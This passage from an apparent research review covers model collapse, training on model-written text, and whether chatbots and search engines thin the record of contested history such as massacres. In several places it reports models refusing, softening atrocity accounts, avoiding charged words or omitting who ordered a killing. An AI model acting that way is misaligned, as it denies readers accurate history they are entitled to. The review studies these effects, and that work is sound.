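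More graphic pages may lose more of their content. The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into refusal dialogues and moral lessons instead of factual rewrites. Their scoring system leaned towards caution, since it used the higher of two programs' scores and sometimes flagged harmless pages. If a survivor's description of a massacre scored a 4, a dialogue about declining a harmful request could replace it. The paper doesn't report how often this happened to historical pages.

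The researchers argue that their models kept important knowledge, since they scored about as well as the standard model on general tests. The average was 42.8 per cent after training on ordinary web text and 42.9 per cent after training on the mixture with rewrites, refusals and moral lessons. On TriviaQA, the test that most directly measures factual recall, the score fell from 35.2 to 33.3 per cent. A two-point difference in one small model could be due to chance, and few trivia questions concern atrocities. A better test would be to ask each model when and where the Duluth lynchings took place and how many people died.

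## Does repeated training on model output erase rare material?

Repeated training on model output erases rare material when the output replaces human text. If developers add model output to the human text instead, performance holds up much better on average, though researchers still expect some rare material to disappear. A detail that every model tends to leave out is harder to protect than one lost by chance, because collecting more text doesn't correct a shared bias.

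### The 2024 experiment

The best-known evidence for model collapse comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then had the model continue passages from those articles, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the cycle.

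One passage described who built parish church towers in the Middle Ages. The first model continued it with a muddled paragraph on revival architecture. By the fifth generation the continuation was a list of languages, and by the ninth it was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The researchers tracked perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 34 equally likely words. The first round of training, on human text, cut perplexity from 115 to 34, and training on generated text raised it again. When they kept a random tenth of the original text in every round, the damage was minor.

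Even without that tenth, the decline had limits. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that perplexity in an earlier version of the experiment settled at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's level.

Over the generations, most of the generated text became more typical, while a small part became stranger than anything the first model would have written. Some of the shift towards typical text may come from beam search, the method the models used to generate it. Beam search compares several possible continuations and keeps the most probable one, so it passes over unusual wording even before any retraining.

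Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare material "early" collapse. In "late" collapse, the output barely resembles the original text and usually has much less variety. Early collapse is the main concern for contested history, because a model can lose a village's testimony about a war and still write fluently about the war.

### How chance removes an account

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error that build up over generations. The main one is statistical, because a finite sample can miss rare items by chance. The second comes from a model's limited capacity. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks may be highest in the gap between them, where there is hardly any data. The third comes from the training procedure, which may fail to find the best possible model even with unlimited text.

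A chance loss can become permanent. In an example from *RAG Collapse*, someone rolls a die ten times, never gets a 2, and reweights the die to match those rolls. The reweighted die can never land on 2. Ten rolls of a fair die miss any given number about 16 per cent of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to texts. Suppose that one text in 10,000 contains a survivor's account of a massacre. The chance that a random sample of 10,000 texts misses it entirely is:

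(1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

A sample of a million texts would contain about 100 copies, and the chance of missing them all is practically zero.

Repetition makes losing the account much more likely with the small sample. If each new corpus is 10,000 texts drawn at random in the same proportions as the previous corpus, the chance of loss rises to about 73 per cent after five rounds and 84 per cent after ten. With a million texts per round, the chance is still below one in ten million after ten rounds. The number of copies at the start therefore matters more than the account's share of the corpus.

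Shumailov and colleagues prove that if this process runs long enough with nothing added, a single item fills the corpus. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that the expected number of rounds this takes grows in proportion to the sample size multiplied by the variety of the starting text. With a corpus the size of the public web, developers could therefore train trillions of models before noticing the effect. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) also found that forgetting is slow in simple statistical models with many samples.

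An event with few accounts can disappear from a corpus long before the corpus collapses completely. A corpus of 10,000 texts would take thousands of rounds to collapse, but it would probably lose an account found in only one of them within two or three rounds.

### Replacing old text or adding to it

In the basic version of the 2024 experiment, each model's output replaced the earlier text. Developers don't work this way, because older web pages and books remain available when they train a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacement with accumulation, in which each round adds model output to everything already collected.

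Researchers trained small language models on a large set of simple children's stories, had each model write a new set of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. Error on unseen stories rose from round to round when each new set replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the new sets were added to it.

Accumulation also gives later models more text, which could have explained the result. The researchers tested this by letting the replacement corpus grow at the same rate but filling it entirely with model output. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories made a difference. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not people, had written those original stories.

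The researchers also proved a limit for linear regression, a much simpler method that fits a straight-line relationship to data. If E is the first model's error, the error after n rounds is:

- with replacement, n × E
- with accumulation, (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

After ten rounds, the error is 10 times E with replacement but only 1.55 times E with accumulation. With accumulation, it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times E, however many rounds follow. This is because the tenth batch is only a tenth of the accumulated data, and since the measure squares errors, its new noise adds only a hundredth of E.

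Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), proves that some of these results hold for practically every run, not just on average. In the simple models Ott studied, collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or earlier data stay in use.

Rare details can disappear even when average error stays within a limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested accumulation on a model that generates pictures of faces. After several rounds, the pictures still varied in major ways, such as gender, but the model no longer seemed to produce glasses and other accessories. If the same happened with text, a model might still describe a famine accurately in outline but stop mentioning a particular village.

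### Eight meanings of collapse

Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions. The examples below apply each definition to a model's writing about a famine.

| Definition of collapse | What it could look like |
|---|---|
| Error rises catastrophically | Accounts of the famine quickly become useless |
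| Error rises at all | Accounts are slightly worse than those of a model trained only on human text |
| Error grows without limit | Each generation is worse than the last, with no plateau |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | Every answer gives the same account |
| More data helps less than before | Adding 1,000 pages about the famine improves the model less than it once would have |
| Distinct groups vanish or merge | The model confuses two famines |
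| The tail disappears | One village's experience drops out |
| Invented material appears | The model describes a relief camp that never existed |

Two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same graph, in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called the rise in error collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the levelling off showed that accumulation avoids collapse.

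Schaeffer and colleagues expect some kinds of model collapse but not others. They don't expect average error to rise catastrophically or without limit, because developers keep old data and improve its quality. They do expect models to lose some rare material, but say nobody knows how much or how quickly. They also note that research on accumulating data had measured average error and had not established what happens to rare material.

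In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) write that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. This is true of a model trained only on its own output, because that output can't restore what the model has lost. But a developer who still has the older text can train a new model on it.

### Tests at larger scale

Most collapse experiments use models far smaller than commercial ones. The largest recent test comes from Meta. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports training more than 1,000 models on up to 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The largest model had three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 24 times as many as OPT-125m.

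The results depended on the kind of synthetic text. Models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary pages reached a given level of error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone, at least with large amounts of data. Training on rephrased pages alone gave no such speedup. Textbook-style chapters that a model wrote from scratch did worse. Models trained only on these chapters had noticeably higher error on many kinds of text, and mixtures with one-third textbook material did better than mixtures with two-thirds.

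The difference makes sense, because a rephrased page still draws its content from a human author. The experiment is closer to commercial practice than the earlier ones, since developers deliberately use both kinds of text. But it covers only one round of training on synthetic text, so it can't show whether losses build up. It also measures average error across 15 sources of general text. The printed part of one rewrite by Maini and colleagues leaves out the date and place of the Duluth lynchings, and a loss like that would hardly change this average.

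### What happens to rare words and facts

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (November 2026), Le directly measured whether rare words remain after repeated training on model output. One experiment used a simple program that predicts each word from the two before it, trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Another used OPT-125m and Wikipedia text. In each round, Le trained a model on a new corpus that mixed fresh human text with the previous model's output, then counted how many of the first corpus's rare words (those outside the 1,000 most common) were still present.

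| Fresh human text in each round | Rare-word coverage, Darwin, after 12 rounds | Rare-word coverage, OPT-125m, after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 59% |
| 10% | 49% | 69% |
| 30% | 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 86% | 89% |

Coverage is measured relative to the first corpus. Even a small amount of human text stopped the decline, but the level at which coverage settled depended on the amount of human text. For the simple program, chance alone explained the losses. A formula that biologists use for the random loss of genes in small populations predicted the program's coverage to within three percentage points.

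OPT-125m kept more rare words than the formula predicted when it trained only on model output. Le restarted every generation from Meta's original version of the model, which had already learned many of those words in earlier training. A developer who returns to an old base model also starts with the rare words that model has learned. Restarting doesn't stop the narrowing altogether, though. *SIGMA* (2026) reports an experiment in which the range of output shrank mildly but steadily over 50 generations, even though each one restarted from the same base model.

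In the Darwin experiment, rare-word coverage stayed at 100 per cent when Le kept every earlier corpus. This was guaranteed, because the measure counts a word as present if it appears even once in the accumulated text. A rare word could still become a smaller share of that text, which is also a form of thinning.

Le also tested recall of facts, using training text about 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities. The text mentioned some people hundreds of times and others about once. With 30 per cent fresh text, models restarted from the original OPT-125m named the right city for 19 per cent of people, compared with 55 per cent for models trained entirely on fresh text. Models that kept their learning from one generation to the next reached 65 per cent, because they added new facts to those they had already learned.

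Models that carry learning over can repeat outdated facts. When Le moved 40 per cent of the people to a new city between generations, these models gave an outdated city for 21 per cent of people. The accepted account of a past event can also change. If historians raise a massacre's death toll after an archive opens, a model could go on repeating the old figure. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no leading developer that had built its models by carrying learning over.

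Filters can speed up the loss of rare material. When Le kept only the half of OPT-125m's output that the model rated most probable, rare-word coverage fell to 5 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for a random half. A filter that favoured rare words, tested on the simple program, preserved more of them but also kept more errors. This is a problem for developers who want to remove bad synthetic text, because an unusual but true account can look much like a mistake.

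### When models drop the same detail every time

The losses in these experiments are mostly random, so different runs lose different things and larger samples lose less. Refusals, softening and cautious editing tend to remove the same kinds of detail each time. If models usually leave out who ordered a massacre, most model-written pages about it will lack that fact, however many pages there are.

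A simple model, devised here as an illustration and not taken from any study, shows how such a bias would build up. It follows one contested detail, such as the name of the army unit responsible, through successive training corpora:

- *h* is the share of independent human pages about the event that include the detail.
- *m* is the share of each new corpus's pages about the event that derive from models.
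- *s* is the fraction of the detail that models drop when they write.
- *r* is the share of pages in the current corpus that include the detail.

Independent pages make up 1 − m of the next corpus and include the detail at rate h. Pages derived from models make up the rest. They include it at rate (1 − s)r, because models pass on only part of what they found in the current corpus. The next corpus therefore has a rate of:

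(1 − m)h + m(1 − s)r

The rate settles when this equals r, which happens at:

r = (1 − m)h / (1 − (1 − s)m)

If models drop half of the detail (s = 0.5) and a tenth of the pages derive from models (m = 0.1), the rate settles at about 95 per cent of h. The table gives results for other values of m, as percentages of h. The first corpus is written entirely by humans, and five rounds of new text follow. In one version each new corpus replaces the old one, and in the other it is added to everything collected so far.

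| Pages derived from models (m) | After five rounds, old text replaced | After five rounds, old text kept | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| 35% | 79% | 84% | 79% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 18% |
| 100% | 3% | 45% | 0% |

The detail disappears completely only if every new page derives from a model. If independent writing continues, the loss eventually stops, and how much there is of such writing determines the level at which it stops. Even if models always left the detail out (s = 1), the rate would settle at 1 − m times the human level, or 65 per cent of it when m is 35 per cent.

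Keeping old text helps less when models repeatedly omit the same detail than when their errors are random. Random errors partly cancel out in a larger collection, but a shared omission pushes every new batch in the same direction. If the batches stay the same size, keeping old text slows the decline in the share of pages that include the detail but doesn't change the final level. The number of pages that include it never falls if developers delete nothing.

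The value of s matters as much as m, and nobody has measured it for a range of historical details. Models failed the neutral-prompt test by Ortu and colleagues roughly 11 to 32 per cent of the time. If they dropped a detail that often, and 35 per cent of pages derived from models, the detail's rate would settle at 85 to 95 per cent of h. The 35 per cent figure is close to the share of new websites with AI text in mid-2025, but the share for pages about a particular event is unknown.

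The illustration assumes that m, s and h stay constant, but each could change. Better models may omit less, and newly opened archives may lead people to include more. Developers' filters could raise or lower m.

It also assumes that a model repeats a detail in proportion to how often it appears in the corpus, but real models may exaggerate majorities. If most pages name the army unit, a model may name it almost every time, and if only a few do, it may hardly ever name it. How a chatbot chooses words can strengthen this effect. Xie and Hu note that settings that make output less random also remove rare material from the generated text, and so from any corpus built on it.

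An outright refusal doesn't fit the formula, because it produces no page. If a refusal leads someone to abandon a planned page, the whole event loses coverage, not just one detail.

### If human writers copy from models

The formula treats human writing as independent of models, but m should also include articles that people write after consulting a chatbot. If models wrote 35 per cent of the pages on an event, and half of the remaining authors took their facts from a model, m would be 67.5 per cent. With s = 0.5, the detail would then settle at 49 per cent of its original rate instead of 79 per cent.

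Le uses a theoretical model to examine what might determine how many people keep doing their own research. Each person either spends resources to find out a fact or asks an AI model, which takes almost none. The next AI model is then trained on what people write. While most people still do research, the AI is accurate and asking it is the better choice. As more people switch to asking, fewer of them add fresh information and accuracy falls. The switching stops when both choices are equally worthwhile.

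At that point, the AI's accuracy depends only on the cost of research. If research costs 30 per cent of the value of a right answer, accuracy settles at 70 per cent, and people are no better off than without AI. If research costs some people more than others, those with the highest costs gain from AI and nobody loses. In one example, accuracy settled at 81 per cent and the average benefit rose from 0.70 to 0.84.

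For facts that don't change, Le's formula for the AI's accuracy has the same form as the one for the contested detail. If each copy loses half the information and research costs 30 per cent, about 54 per cent of the corpus must come from people who do their own research. Le's formula implies that enough people will choose to do so, as long as AI systems don't write too much of the corpus.

This self-correction depends on people finding out when an AI's answers are wrong. Someone who asks which train to catch soon finds out, but a reader told that "villagers lost their lives" may never learn that soldiers shot them, and so has no reason to visit an archive. Research on contested events could therefore fall further than Le's model predicts.

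Le also finds that the problem can be avoided if people can easily check an answer and do their own research when it fails. The average benefit then rises to 0.93, and the arrangement is stable. A link from a chatbot's answer to a digitised document would make checking easier. Le has tested this part of the theory only in simulations, not with real users or trained models.

### Would several different models resist collapse better?

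If models lose different material, each one's output could include what another has lost. Hodel and West tested this idea in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), using groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models. Each group got the same total amount of Wikipedia text, divided equally among its models. After each round, they pooled and shuffled all the text the group had generated, then divided it among the models for the next round of training.

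A single model did best at first because it trained on all the text. But it deteriorated quickly, and its average perplexity across rounds stayed lower than that of the larger groups for only two or three rounds. Over ten rounds, the group of four had the lowest average perplexity. The group of 16 started badly because each model had so little text, but it improved over time.

Having several models helped more when Hodel and West used larger ones. With a 350-million-parameter version of OPT, 16 models did best over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the model output with original text in each round helped the single model most and narrowed the gaps, but the overall pattern remained.

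Part of the effect may arise because each model trained on less text. Once the training text is poor, training on less of it does less damage. Hodel and West concluded from further tests that this couldn't explain the whole result. But they measured perplexity on general Wikipedia text, so the study doesn't show whether the groups kept more rare facts.

The models in the experiment differed because they had learned from different text. Commercial models learn from much of the same web, so using several of them may offer less protection. Using several would also do little about an omission they all share. If 35 per cent of pages were derived from models, and three of four equally popular models dropped half the mentions of a contested detail while the fourth dropped none, the detail would settle at about 83 per cent of its original rate, compared with 79 per cent if all four dropped half.

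Collapse depends on which sources a model learns from as well as how many. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, studied networks of models that train on one another's output. They proved, for a broad class of statistical methods, that a model avoids collapse if everything it learns from traces back, directly or through other models, to a stable source such as human data. Adding a stable source doesn't necessarily make up for an unstable one. In one of their examples, a model that learned from both a stable source and a model trained only on its own output still collapsed.

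### Small languages and communities

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that collapse will reach small languages and marginalised communities first. They accept most of what Schaeffer and colleagues say about exaggerated fears, but object that the estimate of trillions of models assumes a vast supply of text, which many languages don't have.

Part of their argument follows from how sampling works. A language with few pages has fewer copies of each account, so an account can be lost by chance sooner. Model-written text can also outnumber human-written text more easily, as it can for any poorly documented event. Both problems affect the record of a massacre documented mainly in a small language.

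Digitising archives and recording testimony cost money, while a chatbot can produce text in many languages cheaply. Jarvis and colleagues therefore expect the AI share of text to grow fastest in poorer communities. They add that a community that publishes no AI text may become a smaller part of the training corpus, but one that publishes a lot may fill the corpus with poor accounts of its own culture.

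Filtering can add to the loss of rare material. One widely used training corpus excluded any text that contained one of 400 "bad" words, which also removed writing by groups that had reclaimed some of those words. A survivor's testimony that quoted a slur could be lost in the same way.

Their own experiment offers only preliminary support. They used GPT-2, an old model trained mostly on English, to score sentences in several languages by perplexity. Less common languages such as Indonesian and Albanian scored higher than English, meaning that GPT-2 predicted them less accurately. When the researchers mixed in sentences GPT-2 had generated, the scores fell and began to overlap across languages.

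Jarvis and colleagues say the less common languages shifted most, but the two they name as worst affected, Swedish and Polish, are not especially small languages online. The paper also gives the number of generated sentences as 2,000 in one place and 5,000 in another. The test covers only the first step of mixing in generated text, and it measures how predictable sentences are, not whether a model has lost any information about a community.

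Surveys of AI text give mixed support to the prediction about poorer communities. Visokay and colleagues found a higher AI share on English pages than across all languages, but small languages have so few pages that a high share in them might barely change the overall average. Russell and colleagues found the opposite in American newspapers, where AI text was more common in other languages than in English.

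Jarvis and colleagues also rely on a simplified mathematical model in which a developer who wants to cut error tenfold needs ten times as much data if all of it is human-written, but 100 times as much if a tenth is synthetic. Few small language communities could collect that much text. Kang and colleagues found no such penalty when they mixed rephrased English pages with ordinary ones. Nobody has run a comparable test in a language with little text, where the rephrasing model would also be weaker.

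## Did search engines narrow what people read and cite?

Search engines don't appear to have narrowed what people read and cite overall. Since about 1990, scientific citations have spread across a larger share of papers, and in early web data, little-known sites got more visits than their popularity would predict. The main contrary evidence is a 2008 study of journals moving online, which found that scholars cited fewer and newer articles than they otherwise would have. Search is the nearest precedent for retrieval through AI models because it also affects which sources readers see first.

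### When journals went online

Publishers put their journals online at different times and with different numbers of back issues. The sociologist James Evans used these differences to estimate how online access affects citation in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008). Using a database of 34 million articles, Evans compared each journal and subfield with itself as more issues became available online.

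Researchers cited a narrower range of work when more journal issues were available online. Articles cited work that was 5.6 years old on average, and Evans estimated that putting another 15 years of a journal's issues online would reduce this to less than 4.5 years. Each extra year of free issues was associated with a 14 per cent fall in the number of different articles cited.

Evans measured how concentrated citations were with the Herfindahl index, which squares each article's share of all citations and adds up the results. The index is 1 if a single article gets every citation and 0.01 if 100 articles share them equally. Ten more years of issues in commercial databases raised a typical journal's index from 0.088 to 0.105. Free access slightly lowered the index within journals but concentrated citations on the leading journals in each subfield.

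Evans attributed the narrowing to scholars switching from browsing to searching. Someone looking for an article in a bound volume had to turn past others, and might notice a study of a village famine that nobody else had cited. A search skips those pages, and links between articles lead readers to work that their colleagues already consider important. Evans inferred this explanation from citations and did not observe how scholars found the articles they cited.

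### The reply from Montreal

Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, reached the opposite conclusion. They counted the citations that 27 million papers received soon after publication. If it takes a growing share of papers to account for 80 per cent of citations, attention is spreading out.

| Field | Share of papers receiving 80% of citations, 1990 | Same share, 2005 |
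|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 24% | 33% |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 23% | 28% |
| Social sciences | 19% | 28% |
| Humanities | No clear trend | 7.2% |

Fewer papers also went uncited, and the Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, fell. The humanities were the exception, possibly because their scholars often cite books, which this count left out. The evidence is therefore weakest for the field closest to contested history.

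Larivière and colleagues found that citations in medicine and the natural sciences became more concentrated from the 1960s until about 1990, then began to spread out again. They did not test the effect of online access, but it can't have started that change, because most journals went online later.

### Why the measures disagree

Both findings could be true. The Scholarly Kitchen (2008), a blog about academic publishing, pointed out that Evans had studied the effect of online access, while the reply described the overall trend. Evans also found that scholars cited more distinct articles every year. Suppose a field cites 1,000 different articles one year and 1,500 a decade later, but would have cited 1,700 if its journals had stayed print-only. Citation in that field has broadened, but less than it would have without online access.

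Both studies also used limited time windows. Larivière and colleagues counted citations within two or five years of publication, which can't show whether people forget a paper later. Evans's main analysis covered references to work from the previous 20 years, so it missed any change in the use of older work.

The Herfindahl index also falls automatically as a literature grows. It drops from 0.01 with 100 equally cited papers to 0.001 with 1,000, although citations are no more equal than before. Larivière and colleagues acknowledged that the fall in their index reflected this growth, so their other two measures are stronger evidence.

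Uncited papers cause a less obvious problem. *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* (Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière, 2023) examines it using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every article has the same number of citations. In the invented example below, five articles have ten citations each and five have none. Later, each of the uncited articles gains one citation.

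| Stage | Gini, all ten articles | Gini, cited articles only |
|---|---|---|
| Five articles uncited | 0.50 | 0 |
| Each of those five gains one citation | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Attention has spread, but a researcher who counts only cited articles would report a rise in inequality. Kozlowski and colleagues found the same reversal in real data from 1980 to 2020. Concentration fell by 5 to 8 per cent when they included uncited articles, but rose by 4 to 7 per cent when they left those articles out and worked from reference lists.

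Including uncited articles makes more sense for a question about the historical record, because a neglected account's first citation is a gain. The share of articles still uncited after ten years fell from 34 per cent for those published in 1980 to 11 per cent for those published in 2010. Kozlowski and colleagues attribute much of the decline to the growing volume of research from Europe and Asia, so search engines can't account for all of it. They also cite earlier work showing that the most-cited *authors* receive a growing share of citations, even as citations spread across more articles.

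Later evidence on the age of citations goes against Evans. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (Verstak, Acharya and colleagues, 2014) found that the share of citations going to articles at least ten years old rose from about 28 per cent in 1990 to 36 per cent in 2013. The rise was about twice as large in the second half of the period, when publishers digitised their archives and full-text search became common. The timing alone doesn't prove that search caused the rise, and the researchers worked for Google, which runs an academic search engine.

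They also describe a study of visits to a library network's online journals, in which readers who came from search services were much more likely to open older articles than readers who browsed. This contradicts the mechanism Evans proposed. Whether online access held citation back remains unsettled, but there is little sign that it narrowed the literature overall.

### Popular pages and varied searches

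A similar argument about the web is that search engines make popular pages more popular. They rank pages partly by how many other pages link to them. People find the top pages and some link to them, which raises those pages further. The computer scientists Cho and Roy modelled this process and predicted that a new page would take 60 times longer to become popular if everyone found pages through search engines than if nobody used them.

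Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues (2006), in *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, used data on 28,164 websites to test whether search engines concentrate traffic on popular sites. If people only followed links, a site with ten times as many links pointing to it should get about ten times as many visits. If people only searched, and search engines ranked the whole web by links, their model predicted about 63 times as many. Real traffic rose more slowly with links than either prediction, so sites with few links did better than expected.

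Fortunato and colleagues concluded that the model had left out the search terms. A search engine ranks only the pages that match a query, and most queries match a tiny part of the web. Someone who searches for the massacre in Liubar, one of the lesser-known atrocities in the Ukrainian chatbot test, won't see a famous site that never mentions it. In a simplified simulation where each query matched one page in 1,000, the thousand most-linked pages all had about the same chance of a click. Once the researchers used the range of result counts found in real searches, the simulation closely matched the traffic data.

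The traffic figures came from users of one browser toolbar and combined visits from searches with visits from links. A follow-up, *Quantifying Biases in Online Information Exposure* (2018), separated visits by how people reached the site. Overall traffic favoured popular sites more than it had in 2006, possibly because of social media, but search engines favoured them less than any other type of platform in the study.

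This benefit depends on people searching for something specific. People who have never heard of Liubar can't search for it, and if they type "Second World War atrocities" they will mostly see popular pages. *Do Web search engines suppress controversy?* (Gerhart, 2004) tested whether simple searches on five subjects, including Albert Einstein and Belize, would reveal a well-known controversy about each. The results tended to show the "sunny side". The test was small, but it suggests that ranking can produce something like softening even when no page has changed.

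### How a small cost can hide a document

In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts uses "friction" to mean censorship that makes information slower, more expensive or more troublesome to reach without making it unavailable. China's internet filter works partly this way. People can get around it with software that disguises their connection, but many don't bother, especially if they don't know what they are missing. Roberts argues that small obstacles work because most people have limited time and limited interest in politics. A determined researcher can still find an account of a massacre that most of the public never sees.

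Search rankings can make material harder to find even when nobody censors it. Fortunato and colleagues analysed seven million queries sent in 2001 to AltaVista, an early search engine. According to the curve they fitted, the second page of results received about a third as many clicks as the first, and the tenth about 2 per cent as many. Some of this drop occurs because later results are less relevant. Still, a website that moved from the first page to the second could lose most of its readers even though its text hadn't changed.

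In Evans's account, friction had the opposite effect, because the effort of using print led scholars to articles they hadn't looked for. The effect of friction therefore depends on which material becomes harder to reach. Getting a summary from a chatbot takes almost no effort, but checking a source still takes a click, and finding an event the summary omitted requires knowing what to ask. This is close to Peterson's simulation, where easy-to-get AI samples drew learners away from the tails of the distribution.

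### Feeding model answers back into a search index

In 2024, researchers simulated what would happen if model answers filled the index that a search system uses. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, took their title from a theory that people keep quiet when they believe their views are unpopular. They used 200 questions from each of four standard sets of factual questions, and five language models from 2022 and 2023, including GPT-3.5. The simulation had four steps:

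1. The index began with only human-written documents.
2. The models answered each question from memory, and the researchers added the answers to the index.
3. A search system found documents for each question, and the models used them to write new answers.
4. The researchers removed phrases that revealed the answers as AI-written, added the answers to the index, and repeated the process from step 3.

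The first batch of model text immediately filled between 20 and 88 per cent of the top five places in search results, depending on the search method and the questions. It also tended to improve the results at first. On one set of trivia questions, a simple keyword search placed a correct answer in the top five for 82 per cent of questions, up from 62.5 per cent.

Later rounds reversed much of this gain. On two of the question sets, a correct answer appeared in the top five results about a fifth less often in the tenth round than in the first. Human-written documents dropped below 10 per cent of the top 50 results on all four sets, and the top results became more alike.

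The models' average accuracy stayed roughly level, but the search results changed. Correct model-written text increasingly filled the top results for questions the models answered correctly, while documents with the right answer fell in the rankings for questions they got wrong. By the later rounds, fewer than 1 per cent of questions switched between right and wrong from one round to the next. An early mistake about who ordered a massacre could persist in the same way, even if a correct document remained in the index.

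The experiment's conditions strongly favoured model text. If all five models added an answer to every question in each round, the index would hold 50 tailored answers per question by the end, enough to fill the top 50 places. Nobody added new human writing, and the search methods ranked documents by their text, without using links or a site's reputation. Most of the experiment used fixed models, so it shows how a search index can change but not what later models learn in training.

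Real search results have so far differed from the simulation. In the count by the marketing firm Graphite, AI-written articles were much rarer in Google's rankings than among new articles overall. The simulation is more useful as a warning about systems that rank text by wording alone than as a forecast for the web.

### Which sources do AI tools choose?

More recent research looks at which academic papers people find and cite with the help of AI. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied visits to arXiv, an online collection of research papers, before and after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Compared with visitors from Google, visitors from Bing began opening books 26 per cent more often. They also opened newer and less cited papers.

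Authors whose abstracts showed signs of AI use changed their citations in similar ways. They became about 12 per cent more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were slightly newer and no more famous than before. AI tools may therefore lead researchers to newer work, as Evans found for online journals, but also to a wider range of it. Kusumegi and colleagues caution that they can't prove AI caused these changes, because a visitor from Bing may never have used the chatbot, and authors who adopt AI may differ from those who don't.

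*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes less encouraging results from experiments by Algaba and colleagues, in which models writing reference lists strongly favoured recent, highly cited papers from prestigious publications. Human authors can reject such suggestions or look for other papers, which may help explain why their published references didn't narrow in the same way.

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models without the usual signs of a paper's fame. They showed the models random sets of 30 papers on one machine-learning topic, with invented authors, shuffled dates and no citation counts, and let them cite at most ten from each set. Across all 120 papers, the tenth chosen most often received 23 to 30 per cent of the citations, compared with 15.6 per cent if the models had chosen at random.

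The models came from three companies but largely preferred the same papers. Even the best mixture of models kept more than half of the excess concentration, which supports the point that using several models does little to correct an omission they share. Eight human experts who did part of the same task showed no comparable preference, but one of them completed 41 of the 53 exercises, so this is weak evidence about experts in general.

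The models showed a clear preference for certain papers only when they were limited to ten citations. Without that limit, they cited most of the 30. A chatbot that must describe a war in two paragraphs faces a similar limit, and a longer answer might include sources that a short one leaves out.

The researchers also added model-written papers to the collection over several rounds. By the last round, the original papers made up about 8.3 per cent of the collection but received 15.6 per cent of the citations. The models therefore favoured human-written papers when choosing sources, whereas the search systems tested by Chen and colleagues favoured model-written text. The topic was narrow, and neither experiment involved historical sources.

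### What Holocaust scholars fear losing

Search results have misled people about history too. In the white paper by Lee and colleagues, Robert Ehrenreich and Michael Haley Goldman recall that around 2000, a search for "Did the Holocaust really happen?" tended to return malicious sites. Neither search engine developers nor trusted institutions had thought to prepare for that question. In response, the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum expanded its online material and worked with Google to make its site more prominent in the results.

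Ehrenreich and Haley Goldman worry that generated answers will deprive readers of the range of credible sources they could compare and question in search results. Chatbot answers sound authoritative, although no scholar has vetted them. This matters more as fewer survivors remain to speak in classrooms. Ehrenreich and Haley Goldman also note that for over 40 years scholars have raised alarms about new ways of presenting the Holocaust, first in literature, then in films and interactive recordings of survivors. They don't assume that the museum's earlier remedy will work again, and propose classroom trials around the world to learn which teaching methods help.

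In the same white paper, Todd Presner's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, says its earlier research found that models' answers omitted important information unpredictably, avoided politically charged words and gave atrocities uplifting lessons. The group calls the result "Holocaust vibe", an account that feels right but has no reliable connection to evidence. Stock phrases such as "beacon of hope" can crowd out disagreement and less familiar voices.

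Many web pages repeat the same clichés, but a list of search results may also include a testimony or an archive's catalogue. The white paper gives expert judgement and does not measure what readers learn from each format. In the NPR test, chatbots challenged recent false stories more often than search results did, so losing the list doesn't always leave readers worse informed.

### A ranked list and a single answer

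Search results include lower-ranked sources, so a reader can scroll past a museum's page in first place and open a survivor's testimony in eighth. If a chatbot leaves the testimony out of its answer, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. Links beneath the answer help only if they include the testimony or lead to it.

The variety that Fortunato and colleagues found came from different searches leading to different pages. Chatbot users can ask more specific questions and follow up, so they might also reach obscure material. But one model writes all the answers, and the same tendencies can appear in its answers to different questions. This may partly explain why Wright and colleagues found more variety in 40 Google results than in the output of any model they tested.

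Search engines and chatbots also affect future training text differently. A ranking changes who reads a page, and perhaps who links to it or writes about it, but not the page's text. A chatbot produces new wording that people can publish, so it could thin the record even if search never did. It could also add to the record, for example when it explains a Turkish source in English and someone posts the explanation.

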